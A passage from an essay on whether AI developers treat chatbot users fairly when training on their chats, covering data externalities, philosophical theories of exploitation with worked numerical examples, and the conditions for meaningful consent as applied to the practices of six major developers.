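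Acemoglu and colleagues prove that their results don't depend on the measure of information used in the two-user example. The results hold whenever people affect each other if and only if their data are related, more sharing never reduces what the platform learns about anyone, and each person's sharing adds less when others have shared more. The translators' losses might not meet the last condition. Small improvements to a model might do little harm until one makes it good enough to replace human translators, which would do a great deal of harm. Even so, any one of a million translators is very unlikely to make that difference, so her asking price would still be low.

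AI training can also have the kind of positive effect that Bergemann and colleagues describe. Other people's corrections may give Ana a better chatbot, which may be worth more to her than anything she loses. A translator who uses the same chatbot may gain a little from it as a customer and lose much more as a worker. Both would accept very little for their own data, so we can't tell from the price which of them benefits overall.

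The original models apply most directly when a company uses conversations to target advertisements or personalise a service, because the company then wants to predict facts about each user and can do so from the behaviour of similar users.

### Sharing through a mediator

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that users send their data to a trusted mediator instead of directly to the platform. If Ben agrees to sell his data but Ana refuses, the mediator uses Ana's data to remove any information from Ben's that would help predict hers, then passes the rest of Ben's to the platform. Unlike removing names, which protects the person who shared, this method, called decorrelation, protects the person who refused.

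Refusing would now protect all of Ana's privacy, so the platform would have to pay for everything she loses by sharing. With a correlation of 0.9, each user's price would rise from $2.66 to $7.52. A platform that valued complete knowledge of a user at only $6 would no longer buy, because Ana values her privacy at $12. Trades that create value would still go ahead. A tax on all data sales could also stop the harmful trades, but it might stop good ones too, and setting the right tax for each person would require an enormous amount of information.

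The mediator would need everyone's data, including that of people who don't want to share it. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that finding a mediator people trust is a serious obstacle. They suggest it might be enough to let each user decide whether a company may use other people's data to choose that user's advertisements or services. Ana could then stop a company from targeting her based on what Ben does.

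Neither idea would help the translators much. Their work all demonstrates the skill of translation, which is what the developer wants the model to learn. To protect one translator who refused, a mediator would have to remove that skill from everyone else's work, leaving the developer with almost nothing worth buying.

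## When an exchange that benefits both sides is still unfair

The fact that users gain from exchanging their data for a free service doesn't prove that the exchange is fair. Suppose a hardware store usually sells snow shovels for $15 and charges $30 after a blizzard. A customer who needs to clear his drive is better off with a $30 shovel than with none, yet many people would say the store took advantage of him. In the original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer discusses this case and argues that a seller can exploit a buyer, or take unfair advantage of him, even when the buyer gains, if he should have gained more. A low price for data doesn't prove that developers treat users unfairly, though, since data can be cheap simply because it is plentiful.

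The same charge against AI developers has four premises:

1. Users' data creates value for the developer.
2. Users get less than a fair share of that value.
3. The developer secures its larger share by using a bargaining advantage over users.
4. Gaining in this way is wrong, even if users gain too.

Suppose a chatbot is worth $30 a month to Ana, and giving up her data is a loss she values at $2 a month. The developer spends $3 a month to serve her and gets data worth $8. Ana gains $28 a month and the developer gains $5.

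### Objections to the premises

A developer can deny that Ana created any value, since its model would be just as good without her chats. Kates (2022) suggests a reply in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*. He imagines a man who owns an oven and ingredients but can't bake, so he enlists one of several neighbours who could do it. Kates argues that the cake belongs to both of them because they made it together. The man could have picked someone else, which weakens the neighbour's bargaining position, but she still did the baking. Likewise, the developer used Ana's chats, even though it could have managed without them. Her claim may be tiny, though, because the neighbour did all the baking, while Ana is more like one of a hundred million people who each contributed a little.

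Someone can gain a lot from an exchange and still get an unfair price. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If he values his life at $1 million, he gets 99.9% of the joint gain, yet he is still the one we would call exploited. So the fact that Ana gets $28 of a $33 joint gain doesn't show that the developer treated her fairly.

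An exchange can even be fair when one side gets nothing. In an example from *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People*, a tourist asks a passer-by the way to the station. Only the tourist benefits, but nobody is exploited. *Ethics of Buying DNA* similarly argues that customers of genetic-testing companies may freely donate their data. To show that Ana gets too little, a critic needs a standard for how much she should get.

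A defender can also deny that developers use any bargaining advantage. Users can choose among several chatbots, and many can opt out of training. *General Exploitation Theory* points out that a tennis player doesn't exploit her opponent merely by aiming at his weaker stroke. It argues that exploitation requires a gain from some distinct feature of the other party's position, beyond what each side brings to the exchange.

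Ana's position does have such a feature. Wertheimer observes that an exploiter is powerful because he has little at stake and can easily walk away. Without an agreement, Ana would lose $28 a month and the developer would lose $5, a negligible amount for a company with a hundred million users. The more she gains from the service, the less able she is to hold out for better terms. But if a rival chatbot offered her a gain of $25, she would lose only $3 by walking away. Her disadvantage is therefore more serious on a social network that all her friends use than on a chatbot with close substitutes.

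A company can also profit from people without bargaining with them. Wertheimer mentions someone who sells photographs of a person without her knowledge. A developer does something similar when it trains on the chats of users who have never noticed the default setting. For chatbots, this lack of bargaining may support the third premise better than market power does.

### Can it be worse to offer a bad deal than no deal?

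The last premise faces the most direct philosophical challenge. Zwolinski (2008) argues in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* that people are largely mistaken to condemn sellers who raise prices in an emergency. Suppose a man drives a truckload of generators to a town hit by a hurricane and sells them at inflated prices. We wouldn't blame him for staying at home, which would have helped nobody. His buyers are better off because he came, so it is hard to see how coming could be morally worse than staying at home.

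In philosophy, the nonworseness claim holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving them alone if you have no duty to deal with them, you both gain, you both consent, and nobody else is harmed. Richard notes in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that Wertheimer named the claim but rejected it. For AI, the argument would be that no developer had to offer Ana a chatbot, so offering one in return for her data can't wrong her.

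Kates replies that this argument treats the weaker party's share as a gift. A man who bakes a cake alone can give his neighbour as thin a slice as he likes. If she baked it with him, part of the cake is already hers, even though he was free to bake with someone else. Similarly, a developer is free not to train on Ana's chats, but if it does train on them, it may owe her part of the money it makes from them.

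Kates doubts, however, that customers have this kind of claim against a price gouger, because they didn't help make what the gouger sells. So on Kates's view, Ana can complain about what she gets for the data she supplied, but a high subscription price wouldn't exploit her.

Defenders of the nonworseness claim also accept limits on it. Zwolinski (2009) says it supports the view that price gouging is permissible but doesn't show that price gougers are virtuous. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, balance it against another consideration, whether the exchange is truly voluntary. One could also accept the claim by concluding that people who stay at home and help nobody are more blameworthy than we thought.

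Even if the exchange is wrong, it doesn't follow that a government should ban it. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) defends the view that an employer can wrong a worker through a deal that outsiders should still leave alone. A ban on trading data for chatbot access could cost Ana $28 a month. A rule requiring better terms might help her, but only if the developer would still offer the service. Wertheimer thinks such rules can work when the seller is a monopolist with profits to give up, but not in a highly competitive market, where sellers can't afford better terms.

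### Four standards of a fair return

**The competitive price.** Wertheimer himself proposes that a fair price is the one well-informed people would reach in a competitive market. Richard explains this with a motorist, Joe, who is stuck in a snowstorm and would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow. Jane would tow him for 50. If she is the only rescuer, she can charge 100, but if Ann turns up and is also willing to do it for 50, neither can charge more. On Wertheimer's account, 50 is the fair price even if Ann never turns up. John Locke applied the same idea in the seventeenth century, writing that a merchant may sell corn at the going rate in a town near famine, but may not charge a ship's captain in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100.

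If several developers could each serve Ana for $3 a month and earn $8 a month from her data, one that kept the $5 difference would lose her to a rival that paid her $1, and that rival would lose her to one that paid $2. By the end of the bidding, Ana would get a free chatbot and $5 a month in cash.

Kates objects that competition can produce very low prices when there are many sellers. He argues that even in a perfect market, sweatshop workers would earn less than they contribute, because there are far more of them than there are jobs. Data is even more plentiful than their labour. Richard argues that employers in an efficient labour market can still fail to pay a fairer wage, because reaching it would cost everyone involved too much. Ana's case could easily be like this, since negotiating with her individually might cost the developer more than $5.

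**A share in proportion to contribution.** Kates holds that people who make something together should divide the gains according to how much each contributed, but he doesn't say how to measure contribution. Suppose users as a group deserve half of what their data earns, which is the share the Shapley value would give them if they counted as one participant and the developer as the other. Ana's share of the $8 is then $4. She already gets a service that costs $3 to provide, so the developer owes her another $1.

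This counts the chatbot at its $3 cost rather than the $30 it is worth to Ana. We normally think about fair prices this way. A customer who would have paid $100 for a $15 shovel doesn't owe the store an extra $85. A defender might still call this a trick, since Ana would much rather have the chatbot than $3. Counted at $30, the chatbot would outweigh her data even if she deserved credit for the whole $8.

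The result also depends on whether we measure a user's marginal or average contribution. In 1933, the economist Joan Robinson defined exploitation as paying less for labour, or anything else used in production, than its marginal net product. If one more user's data adds only ten cents, a user who receives a chatbot that costs $3 to provide gets far more than that and is not exploited by her definition. But measuring marginal contribution treats every user as the last to join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the average product as an alternative, which would be $8 if the data earns $8 per user.

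**An equal split** of the $33 joint gain would give Ana and the developer $16.50 each. Ana now gets $28 of that, so she would have to pay the developer $11.50 a month. Under the same rule, the hiker would owe the water seller almost half a million dollars. These results are a good reason not to rely on an equal split, and few current theories of exploitation do.

John Nash's bargaining solution is a more careful version of this standard. It is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal. When gains are measured in money, the two sides share them equally. If Ana's only alternative is no chatbot, the result is again $16.50 each. If she could gain $25 from a rival chatbot while the developer had no replacement for her, they would be dividing only the remaining $8. Ana should then end up with $29 and the developer with $4, so it would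 owe her $1 a month. However, Nash's solution takes people's alternatives as given, so a developer could reduce Ana's supposedly fair share by making it hard to move old chats to a rival.

Under the nonworseness claim, Ana has no complaint as long as she gains, she consents, and nobody else is harmed. The claim therefore makes the present terms acceptable, along with almost any others. The developer could add a fee of $27.99 a month, leaving Ana with a gain of one cent, and still not wrong her.

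### Changing the numbers

The table shows what Ana should receive or pay each month, on top of getting the chatbot for free. The contribution column credits users with half the data's value.

| Case | Competitive price | Contribution | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Receives $5 | Receives $1 | Pays $11.50 |
| Developer's cost rises from $3 to $8 | No payment | Pays $4 | Pays $14 |
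| Data worth $50 instead of $8 | Receives $47 | Receives $22 | Receives $9.50 |
| Chatbot worth $4 instead of $30 | Receives $5 | Receives $1 | Receives $1.50 |

The second case could arise if the original $3 covered only the cost of answering Ana's questions, not her share of the cost of building the model. The competitive price of the chatbot would then be exactly zero. To judge a real chatbot by this standard, we would need the developer's full costs, which outsiders rarely know.

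In the last case, the chatbot is worth $26 less to Ana, but she should still receive the same amount under the competitive and contribution standards. Surveys of how much people value free services therefore can't show that the exchange is fair by either standard. They do matter under an equal split, but there a high valuation means users should pay more.

The nonworseness claim implies that the present terms are permissible in all four cases. It ceases to apply only if Ana loses overall, for example if giving her data costs her $35 because a model might reveal something about her health. Presumably she wouldn't knowingly agree to that, so in practice the verdict changes when users misjudge what they are giving up.

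The comparison with a competitive market also gives the opposite result if $8 is only an average and one more user's data adds ten cents. Competing developers would then offer Ana at most ten cents for data that costs her $2 to give. She would keep her data and pay $3 for the chatbot, for a gain of $27. By that measure, she is $1 better off under the present terms than in a competitive market.

The same numbers give a different result if sharing data is considered separately from using the chatbot. If Ana can turn off training and keep the chatbot, she gains $30 without sharing and $28 with it. Sharing then costs her $2, while the developer gains $8. The nonworseness claim doesn't cover this, because only the developer gains from the sharing. Splitting the $6 net gain from her data equally would require the developer to pay Ana $5, whereas splitting the gains from the whole exchange equally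 had Ana paying the developer $11.50.

If a developer can offer a free chatbot only because most people leave training on, we should judge whether the exchange as a whole is fair to users as a group. If other revenue would cover the cost anyway, we should judge the use of their data separately from the free service, and the case for paying users is much stronger.

### A puzzle that labels images

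Before buying concert tickets, Ana has to click all the squares in a picture that contain part of a bus. The puzzle, a reCAPTCHA, keeps out automated programs, and her clicks can also label images for training a vision model. If it takes her ten seconds, an annotator paid $9 an hour would earn 2.5 cents in the same time.

If Ana would have faced an equally long puzzle anyway, the labelling takes her no extra time. The puzzle firm then benefits from her work without harming her, like a driver who follows another car's tail lights through fog. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this harmless parasitism, and under the nonworseness claim there is nothing wrong with it. Under the contribution standard, Ana still has a claim to part of the 2.5 cents because she did the labelling. Under the competitive standard, the money might go to the ticket seller instead, since puzzle firms would compete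 for websites, not visitors. The ticket seller would get cheaper security, and Ana would benefit only if it lowered its prices.

Suppose instead that the firm adds ten seconds to the puzzle just to collect more labels. Ana is now doing unpaid work that she can't skip if she wants her tickets. The nonworseness claim still permits this because she would rather do the longer puzzle than miss the concert, but that conclusion is hard to accept. Ten seconds is trivial for one person, but over a hundred million puzzles the extra time adds up to about 278,000 hours.

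### A volunteer whose posts the forum sells

A retired plumber spends ten years answering questions on a forum for free, and the forum then licenses its archive to an AI developer for $60 million a year. Wertheimer thinks it would be odd to say that a hospital exploits its volunteers just because it doesn't pay them, and the forum could say the same about the plumber. But the plumber could reasonably object that he wrote his answers to help people with leaking pipes, just as someone who gives blankets to a homeless shelter could object if the shelter sold them to a hotel, even if it had every legal right to do so.

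If the plumber wrote one in every 100,000 of the archive's useful answers, he would get $600 a year under the contribution standard, or $300 if the forum deserved half the fee. An equal split of the gains has a stranger result, since he would get less money the more he enjoyed answering questions. Under the nonworseness claim, he has no complaint as long as the licence doesn't take away the readers he wrote for.

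The competitive price of an answer for AI training depends on when the forum user wrote it. If nobody was buying forum posts for that use when he wrote his early answers, their competitive price was zero. The forum was simply lucky, like someone who buys a painting before the artist becomes famous. The answers he writes after the licence are different, because by then the forum knows it can sell them.

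Benjamin Ferguson's theory of exploitation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports treating the two periods differently. He argues that someone exploits another person only if they gain unfairly and either believe that the gain wrongs that person or are negligent in not believing it. A forum that had no thought of selling posts wouldn't meet the second condition, but one that signed a licence and didn't tell the volunteers who were still writing posts might meet it.

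### A translator whom the model replaces

A translator uses a free chatbot for two years and corrects its drafts. The chatbot is worth $28 a month to her, so she gains $672. The developer trains its model on her corrections and those of a million other translators. Her customers switch to the improved model, and she loses $5,000 a year.

Refusing the bargain would have cost her the $672 without saving her income, because the other translators' corrections would have been enough to train the model. So although she seems to have made a terrible bargain, the developer appears to have done nothing wrong under the nonworseness claim.

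Mutual benefit justifies an exchange only if the exchange harms nobody else. If each translator's corrections cause a millionth of the damage to translators' incomes, they cost every other translator half a cent a year. That is negligible for each of them, but it adds up to about $5,000 across the profession, far more than the translator gains from the chatbot. Kates makes a similar point about wages: a worker who accepts less than a fair wage weakens the position of others holding out for one, so her consent doesn't settle whether the wage is acceptable.

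A defender could reply that losing customers to a cheaper rival isn't the kind of harm that makes an exchange wrong. Otherwise every successful invention would wrong somebody. The translators' former customers also benefit from cheaper translation. The translators can answer that they have a claim candle makers never had against light bulb makers, because the rival learned from the translators' work.

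But that claim is for a share of what their work earned, not for the income they lost. With the original figures, the contribution standard would give each translator another $12 a year and the competitive price would give her $60, both far less than $5,000. A translator who wants compensation for her lost livelihood needs a different argument, such as that people who gain from automation owe something to those who lose by it, including those who supplied no data.

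## What meaningful consent requires, and whether users give it

Even if a developer paid Ana a fair price for her chats, by whichever standard one prefers, she could still complain if it had never asked her, because it would have taken something she was entitled to keep to herself. Consent allows someone to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient without her consent is usually committing assault.

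People use the word for two different things, which Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp separated in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A patient consents in the full sense when she understands an operation and freely authorises it. She consents in a procedural sense when she does what the hospital's rules require, such as signing a form, even if she never read it. Clicking "Accept" is consent in the procedural sense. Whether it is also meaningful depends on four conditions:

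- **Knowledge.** The person knows the facts that might change her decision.
- **Voluntariness.** She can refuse at a reasonable cost, and nobody tricks or pressures her.
- **Specificity.** She agreed to this use, and not just to something vaguely like it.
- **Withdrawal.** She can change her mind, at least about what happens from then on.

All four requirements come in degrees, and consent must meet them more fully when a person has more to lose. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry, and nobody needs a briefing before lending a pen.

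### What six developers ask of their users

King and colleagues studied what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were telling chatbot users in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on chats by default. They collected 28 documents, starting from each company's main privacy policy and following links to its other policies and help pages. One researcher sorted the passages into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and another checked the sorting. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the conclusion about Amazon is based on a notice inside its chatbot. The study is good evidence of what the companies allow themselves to do, but not of how many chats they use.

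The table updates this using the companies' own pages where possible. The Amazon entry still comes from King and colleagues, and the Meta entry comes from *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI).

| Developer | Training on consumers' chats | How a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2025) | On | No method given |
| Anthropic | On if the user agrees | Turn off a switch, or use incognito chats |
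| Google | On for adults | Turn off "Keep activity", or use temporary chats |
| Meta (2025) | On | No method for chats; in Europe, a form for public posts |
| Microsoft | On | Turn off a switch |
| OpenAI | On | Turn off a switch, or use temporary chats |

Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic collects consumers' chats for training by default. Until autumn 2025, it trained only on the chats of consumers who had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented its new terms as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, but BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reported that the company wouldn't turn on data collection automatically.

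In 2025, existing Claude users had to answer a pop-up about training by 8 October to keep using the service, so Anthropic didn't enrol people who ignored it. But according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon*, the pop-up had a big blue Accept button that opted users in and a smaller switch for opting out. Anthropic now tells users, in *Is my data used for model training?*, that it trains on their chats if they choose to allow it. That overstates how deliberately people chose if they just clicked Accept.

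Anthropic also keeps chats longer if users allow training, for five years instead of 30 days. King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep some or all chats indefinitely. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but it keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

### Do users know?

King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters would take hundreds of hours. They needed six documents to work out what OpenAI does with chats from ChatGPT alone. Companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents, which contain many of the details on AI training.

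Shorter policies wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). A notice simple enough to understand leaves out details that matter, but people can't or won't read one that includes them.

The paradox is less severe for chatbots than for the advertising networks that Barocas and Nissenbaum had in mind, where data passes through many companies. Ana mainly needs to know that the company trains on her chats, that strangers may read them, that the company can't fully undo the training, and where to turn training off. Google has come close to telling users this in a few lines. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes an in-app message that began "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI" and explained how to stop it.

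Many users doubt that their chats stay private. When Tran and colleagues asked ChatGPT users whether their chats would stay private, the average answer was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). But a user can have a general suspicion that companies misuse data without knowing that she can turn off training.

The best evidence on how many people know about a particular AI training plan comes from Germany. In 2025, Meta began training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, including posts from years earlier. The privacy group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 German Meta users. Noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. Another 66% didn't want it to, according to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German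 users, Noyb survey says* (2025). The remaining 27% took neither side. Separately, 27% of users hadn't heard of the plan.

noyb has a stake in these results, since it was considering a class action against Meta when it published them. The question of what people *want* also favours its case. A user may not want Meta to train on her holiday photos but accept it in return for free Instagram, just as few people want to see advertisements. The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many would agree if Meta asked. Still, 66% is too large a majority to put down to wording alone.

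The awareness figures depend less on how people interpreted "want". Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Some people presumably saw the message and forgot it. But since 73% had heard of the plan, many must have learned about it elsewhere. If a company's plans got less press coverage, more of its users would probably be uninformed.

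Even a careful reader can't know everything relevant. Daniel Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) argues that people can't weigh the harm from sharing one piece of data, because the harm often depends on what companies later combine it with. Neither Ana nor OpenAI can predict what a model trained in 2030 will be able to infer from her chats. Ana can still consent, since people knowingly take uncertain risks all the time, but the developer would have to tell her that the risk is uncertain.

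### When silence counts as agreement

Most users leave the setting for AI training unchanged, without explicitly accepting or refusing. Silence can be consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if people know they are being asked, have a clear period in which to object, can object easily, and won't suffer badly for objecting.

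Meta's launch in Europe met some of these conditions. It announced the plan in April and began training on 27 May, as Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) reported. It sent notices and offered a form that didn't require users to give a reason. An Icelandic government page, Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence*, told people that without an objection, the processing would be "deemed approved". That is a reasonable way to describe someone who read the notice and shrugged. It is wrong for the quarter or so of users who hadn't heard of the plan. (Meta itself doesn't claim to have their consent, since it relies on legitimate interest.)

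A switch in a settings menu is a weaker way of asking for consent, because the company may never visibly put the question to the user. Refusing can also take effort. PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram AI tagging tool* describes a study in which 8 of 10 apps opted users in by default, and refusing took eight separate actions each on Facebook and Instagram. A ChatGPT user quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) complained that OpenAI had renamed the setting while the guides still used the old name. Another reported that a policy update had switched it back on. These are individual complaints, and the second could have been a bug, but if a user has to keep checking the setting, the company hasn't really accepted her refusal.

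Experiments on other kinds of permission show that the default can matter a lot. Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse, in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), asked people whether a researcher could contact them about more health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, and nearly all were counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to say no. So perhaps half of the people who seemed to consent under the second version would not have ticked a box to say yes. The proportion could differ for AI training, since people may care more about their chats than about an occasional survey.

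Developers know how many of their users opt out, but they don't seem to publish the number. The closest available figure comes from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who discuss emotional matters with chatbots. Among participants shown the training opt-out, 14% had used it for such conversations, while 46% of those shown an option to delete a conversation had used that option.

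Indifference does not easily explain this gap, because people who delete a conversation evidently care what happens to it. Participants found the training opt-out difficult to understand, and it made them less willing to use a chatbot than deletion did. Deletion is easier to understand but gives less protection against training than users may think. OpenAI promises in its *Europe privacy policy* to remove deleted chats within 30 days, unless the user had allowed training and OpenAI has already stripped the chats of identifying details and separated them from the user's account.

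### Is the choice voluntary?

By one test, Ana's choice is very free, because she can refuse training in about a minute and keep the same ChatGPT. A patient who must accept a risky operation or stay ill is in a worse position. Anthropic and Microsoft also let people refuse training and keep using their chatbots.

Google makes it harder to refuse. According to the notice quoted by ConductAtlas, the "Keep activity" setting controls both whether Google trains on a user's chats and whether those chats appear in her history. A student who wants to find last week's physics explanation must therefore let Google train on her questions or save her chats some other way. Google could separate the two, as OpenAI does. Turning the setting off also doesn't prevent Google from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

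HmbBfDI found that European users of Meta's chatbot had no way to object to training on their conversations, even if they had objected to the use of their posts. They could refuse only by not using the chatbot. That condition may be acceptable, since there are plenty of other chatbots. It would be much harder to accept for Facebook or Instagram, where a user's friends may not plan to leave.

The wording of a setting can put subtler pressure on users than a price does. OpenAI labels its switch for training on chats "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this guilt-shaming, because a user who turns it off seems to be letting other people down. That seems a little strong, since training on chats plausibly does improve the model for everyone, and the label would be misleading only if it didn't. But the label mentions a benefit and no risk, and users who read it have usually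 come to the settings page because they are worried about a risk.

Business customers get better terms than individuals. OpenAI doesn't train on companies' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic's new consumer terms didn't apply to its commercial customers. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. Even people with paid personal accounts have to opt out of training, which weakens the explanation developers may give, that businesses pay more. A likelier reason is that companies have lawyers who read the terms and would refuse training by default.

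Consent also requires someone who is able to give it. King and colleagues conclude that four of the six developers appear to train on children's chats. The children in Google's case are teenagers who have opted in. The researchers infer the same practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because these companies accept users from the age of 13 and mention no exception, though the paper's summary table lists Amazon as not allowing such accounts. Microsoft said it didn't train on the chats of signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic didn't accept users under 18. OpenAI's European policy now requires under-18s to have a parent's permission to use its services, but a parent who agrees to let a 14-year-old use ChatGPT for homework may never have thought about training.

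### Agreement to what?

People post for particular audiences. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Tran and colleagues use, whether information is private or public depends on the setting and its expectations about who learns what and why. A patient who tells her doctor about a drinking problem hasn't agreed to let him tell her employer. On this theory, someone who posted publicly on Instagram in 2012 didn't agree to have the post used to train a language model, even though anyone could read it. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, made a similar point in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, calling the new use a substantial shift that may not fit the purpose for which Meta collected the posts.

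With chats, the company can at least state the purpose before the user types anything, but it usually describes that purpose very broadly. Google lists "Develop new services" among its uses of Gemini data. That could cover a better spelling checker or a system that does Ana's job, and she might well agree only to the spelling checker.

OpenAI's European policy shows that a developer can ask for consent more precisely when it chooses to or has to. OpenAI asks people on its two cheapest plans for consent before using their past chats to personalise advertisements, but it trains on the same chats unless they object. A person could reasonably mind the training more, since she can turn off personalised advertisements later and see the difference.

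Tran and colleagues tested whether users care about such distinctions. They showed each person 30 short scenarios, varying who received the user's chats, for what purpose, and under what safeguards, and asked them to rate how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. Changing the purpose from improving the user's experience to training future models made no detectable difference, and it didn't matter whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company. Ratings were about four points lower when nobody had informed the user, but they were as high when the user was only told about the collection as when the user was asked for consent in advance.

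These results seem to undermine the demand for specific consent, but there are other possible explanations. Each scenario contained seven varying details, and people may have been skimming by the twentieth. The phrase "asked for consent" doesn't specify whether the user said yes. People who dislike the whole practice may also see little point in ranking its versions. Ratings were low throughout, and even a scenario with every safeguard, in which a hospital had asked in advance and received anonymised chats, scored about 41, below neutral.

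Terms also change after people have agreed to them. Anthropic applied its 2025 terms to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed, so resuming a chat from 2024 could make it available for training. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, reports that LinkedIn began training on profiles and public posts in the EU, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong in 2025, but let users opt out. In December 2025, Meta started using conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertisements and content. It excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea, and gave users elsewhere no opt-out.

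People who joined LinkedIn to find a job and filled in their profiles over ten years can't easily undo that when the terms change. A notice and an opt-out give them some protection. Asking for their consent again would give them more, and Anthropic's pop-up shows that a developer can ask every active user. The pop-up would have been a good model if its switch had not been preset.

### Why withdrawal comes too late

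A user who withdraws from AI training can't get her data back out of a model already trained on it. Training on her chat changes a huge number of parameters very slightly, and later examples change the same parameters again, so the model has no separate file of her chat that someone could delete. The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model from the start without her data, and no developer would do that for one person. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told users that, with current technology, a later objection can't reverse past training.

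Withdrawing consent therefore affects only future training, and companies differ in which data they promise to exclude from it. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user opts out, the company stops using her new and stored chats in later training runs, but her data stays in finished models and in any training already under way. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on *new* conversations. If Ana told a chatbot about an illness in March and opted out in April, Anthropic's rule would keep that chat out of training runs that began after she opted out, while OpenAI's wording would allow its use in the next model. Since developers replace their models often, this difference may matter more in practice than the fact that data stays in any single model.

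A choice can be acceptable even if it can't be undone, as with getting a tattoo, giving an interview or donating blood. But when withdrawal can't protect someone, the other conditions for consent matter more, and an opt-out default weakens them. A user who finds the opt-out setting after two years has lost the chance to refuse for that period without ever having made a decision.

How much she has lost depends on what the model learned from her chats. If they made it slightly better at writing to landlords, removing them would change almost nothing. But if it memorised her address, one training run is enough to cause harm. King and colleagues note that language models are known to repeat personal data from their training sets, and that people have got past the companies' safeguards against this.

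Some researchers are trying to make withdrawal possible. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data is active in the model. This approach suits a publisher or hospital with a large collection better than it suits millions of separate users.

### The other people in a chat

Ana's letter to her landlord contains his name, his address and her opinion of him. Last month she asked ChatGPT how to support her sister through a divorce. She can consent to training on what she wrote about herself, but her landlord and sister haven't agreed to training on what she wrote about them, and they have no setting for opting out.

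Companies largely leave it to users to get other people's consent. Google asks people to get permission before recording others and to upload only what they have the rights to, but almost nobody complaining to a chatbot about a landlord will ask the landlord's permission first. Someone who objected to Meta's AI training in Europe could protect her own posts but not a photograph of her on a friend's account. According to Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), she had to ask the friend to object or to delete the photograph. People without a Meta account could object through a separate form, but they had to provide more details than account holders did, along with supporting documents.

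Data externalities are a problem for consent as well as for prices. If a few people reveal both their habits and their health, a company can infer everyone else's health from their habits alone. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority. But requiring consent from everyone the inference might cover would go too far, because then nobody could publish a medical statistic.

Removing names and other identifying details before training protects the sister whether or not anyone asked her, so it protects third parties better than consent does. Microsoft was the only developer in the study by King and colleagues that described removing such details specifically from chats. OpenAI says in *Consumer privacy* that it removes personal identifiers from its training sets wherever possible and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Neither method fully protects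 third parties, since a chat about a divorce in a small town can identify the couple without naming them.

### In defence of the present arrangement

Hundreds of millions of people still use chatbots after years of news stories about AI training, but this is weak evidence that they accept training. Defenders can argue that these people would stop or opt out if they seriously minded. Continued use does show that they prefer a chatbot with training to no chatbot. However, ChatGPT users can turn training off and keep the chatbot. Leaving training on is therefore better evidence of what they prefer, but only among people who know about the setting.

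In the noyb survey, 66% of respondents didn't want Meta to use their data and only 27% hadn't heard of the plan, so at least 39% had heard of it and didn't want it. ITPro's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data* quotes Meta as saying that users could object "at any time". If most of the people who knew of the plan and didn't want it never objected, ignorance of the plan can't be the reason. Either they didn't know how to object, or they didn't mind enough to spend a few minutes on it. The number of objections Meta received would help to settle this.

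Minding only a little is sensible if little is at stake. Training on most chats would realistically make a future model only very slightly better. We don't demand careful consent for trivial things, and constant requests for it would be a nuisance, as cookie banners are. A user who wants to keep something private can open a temporary or incognito chat for that conversation. This option is the best part of the defence because it lets her treat different chats differently.

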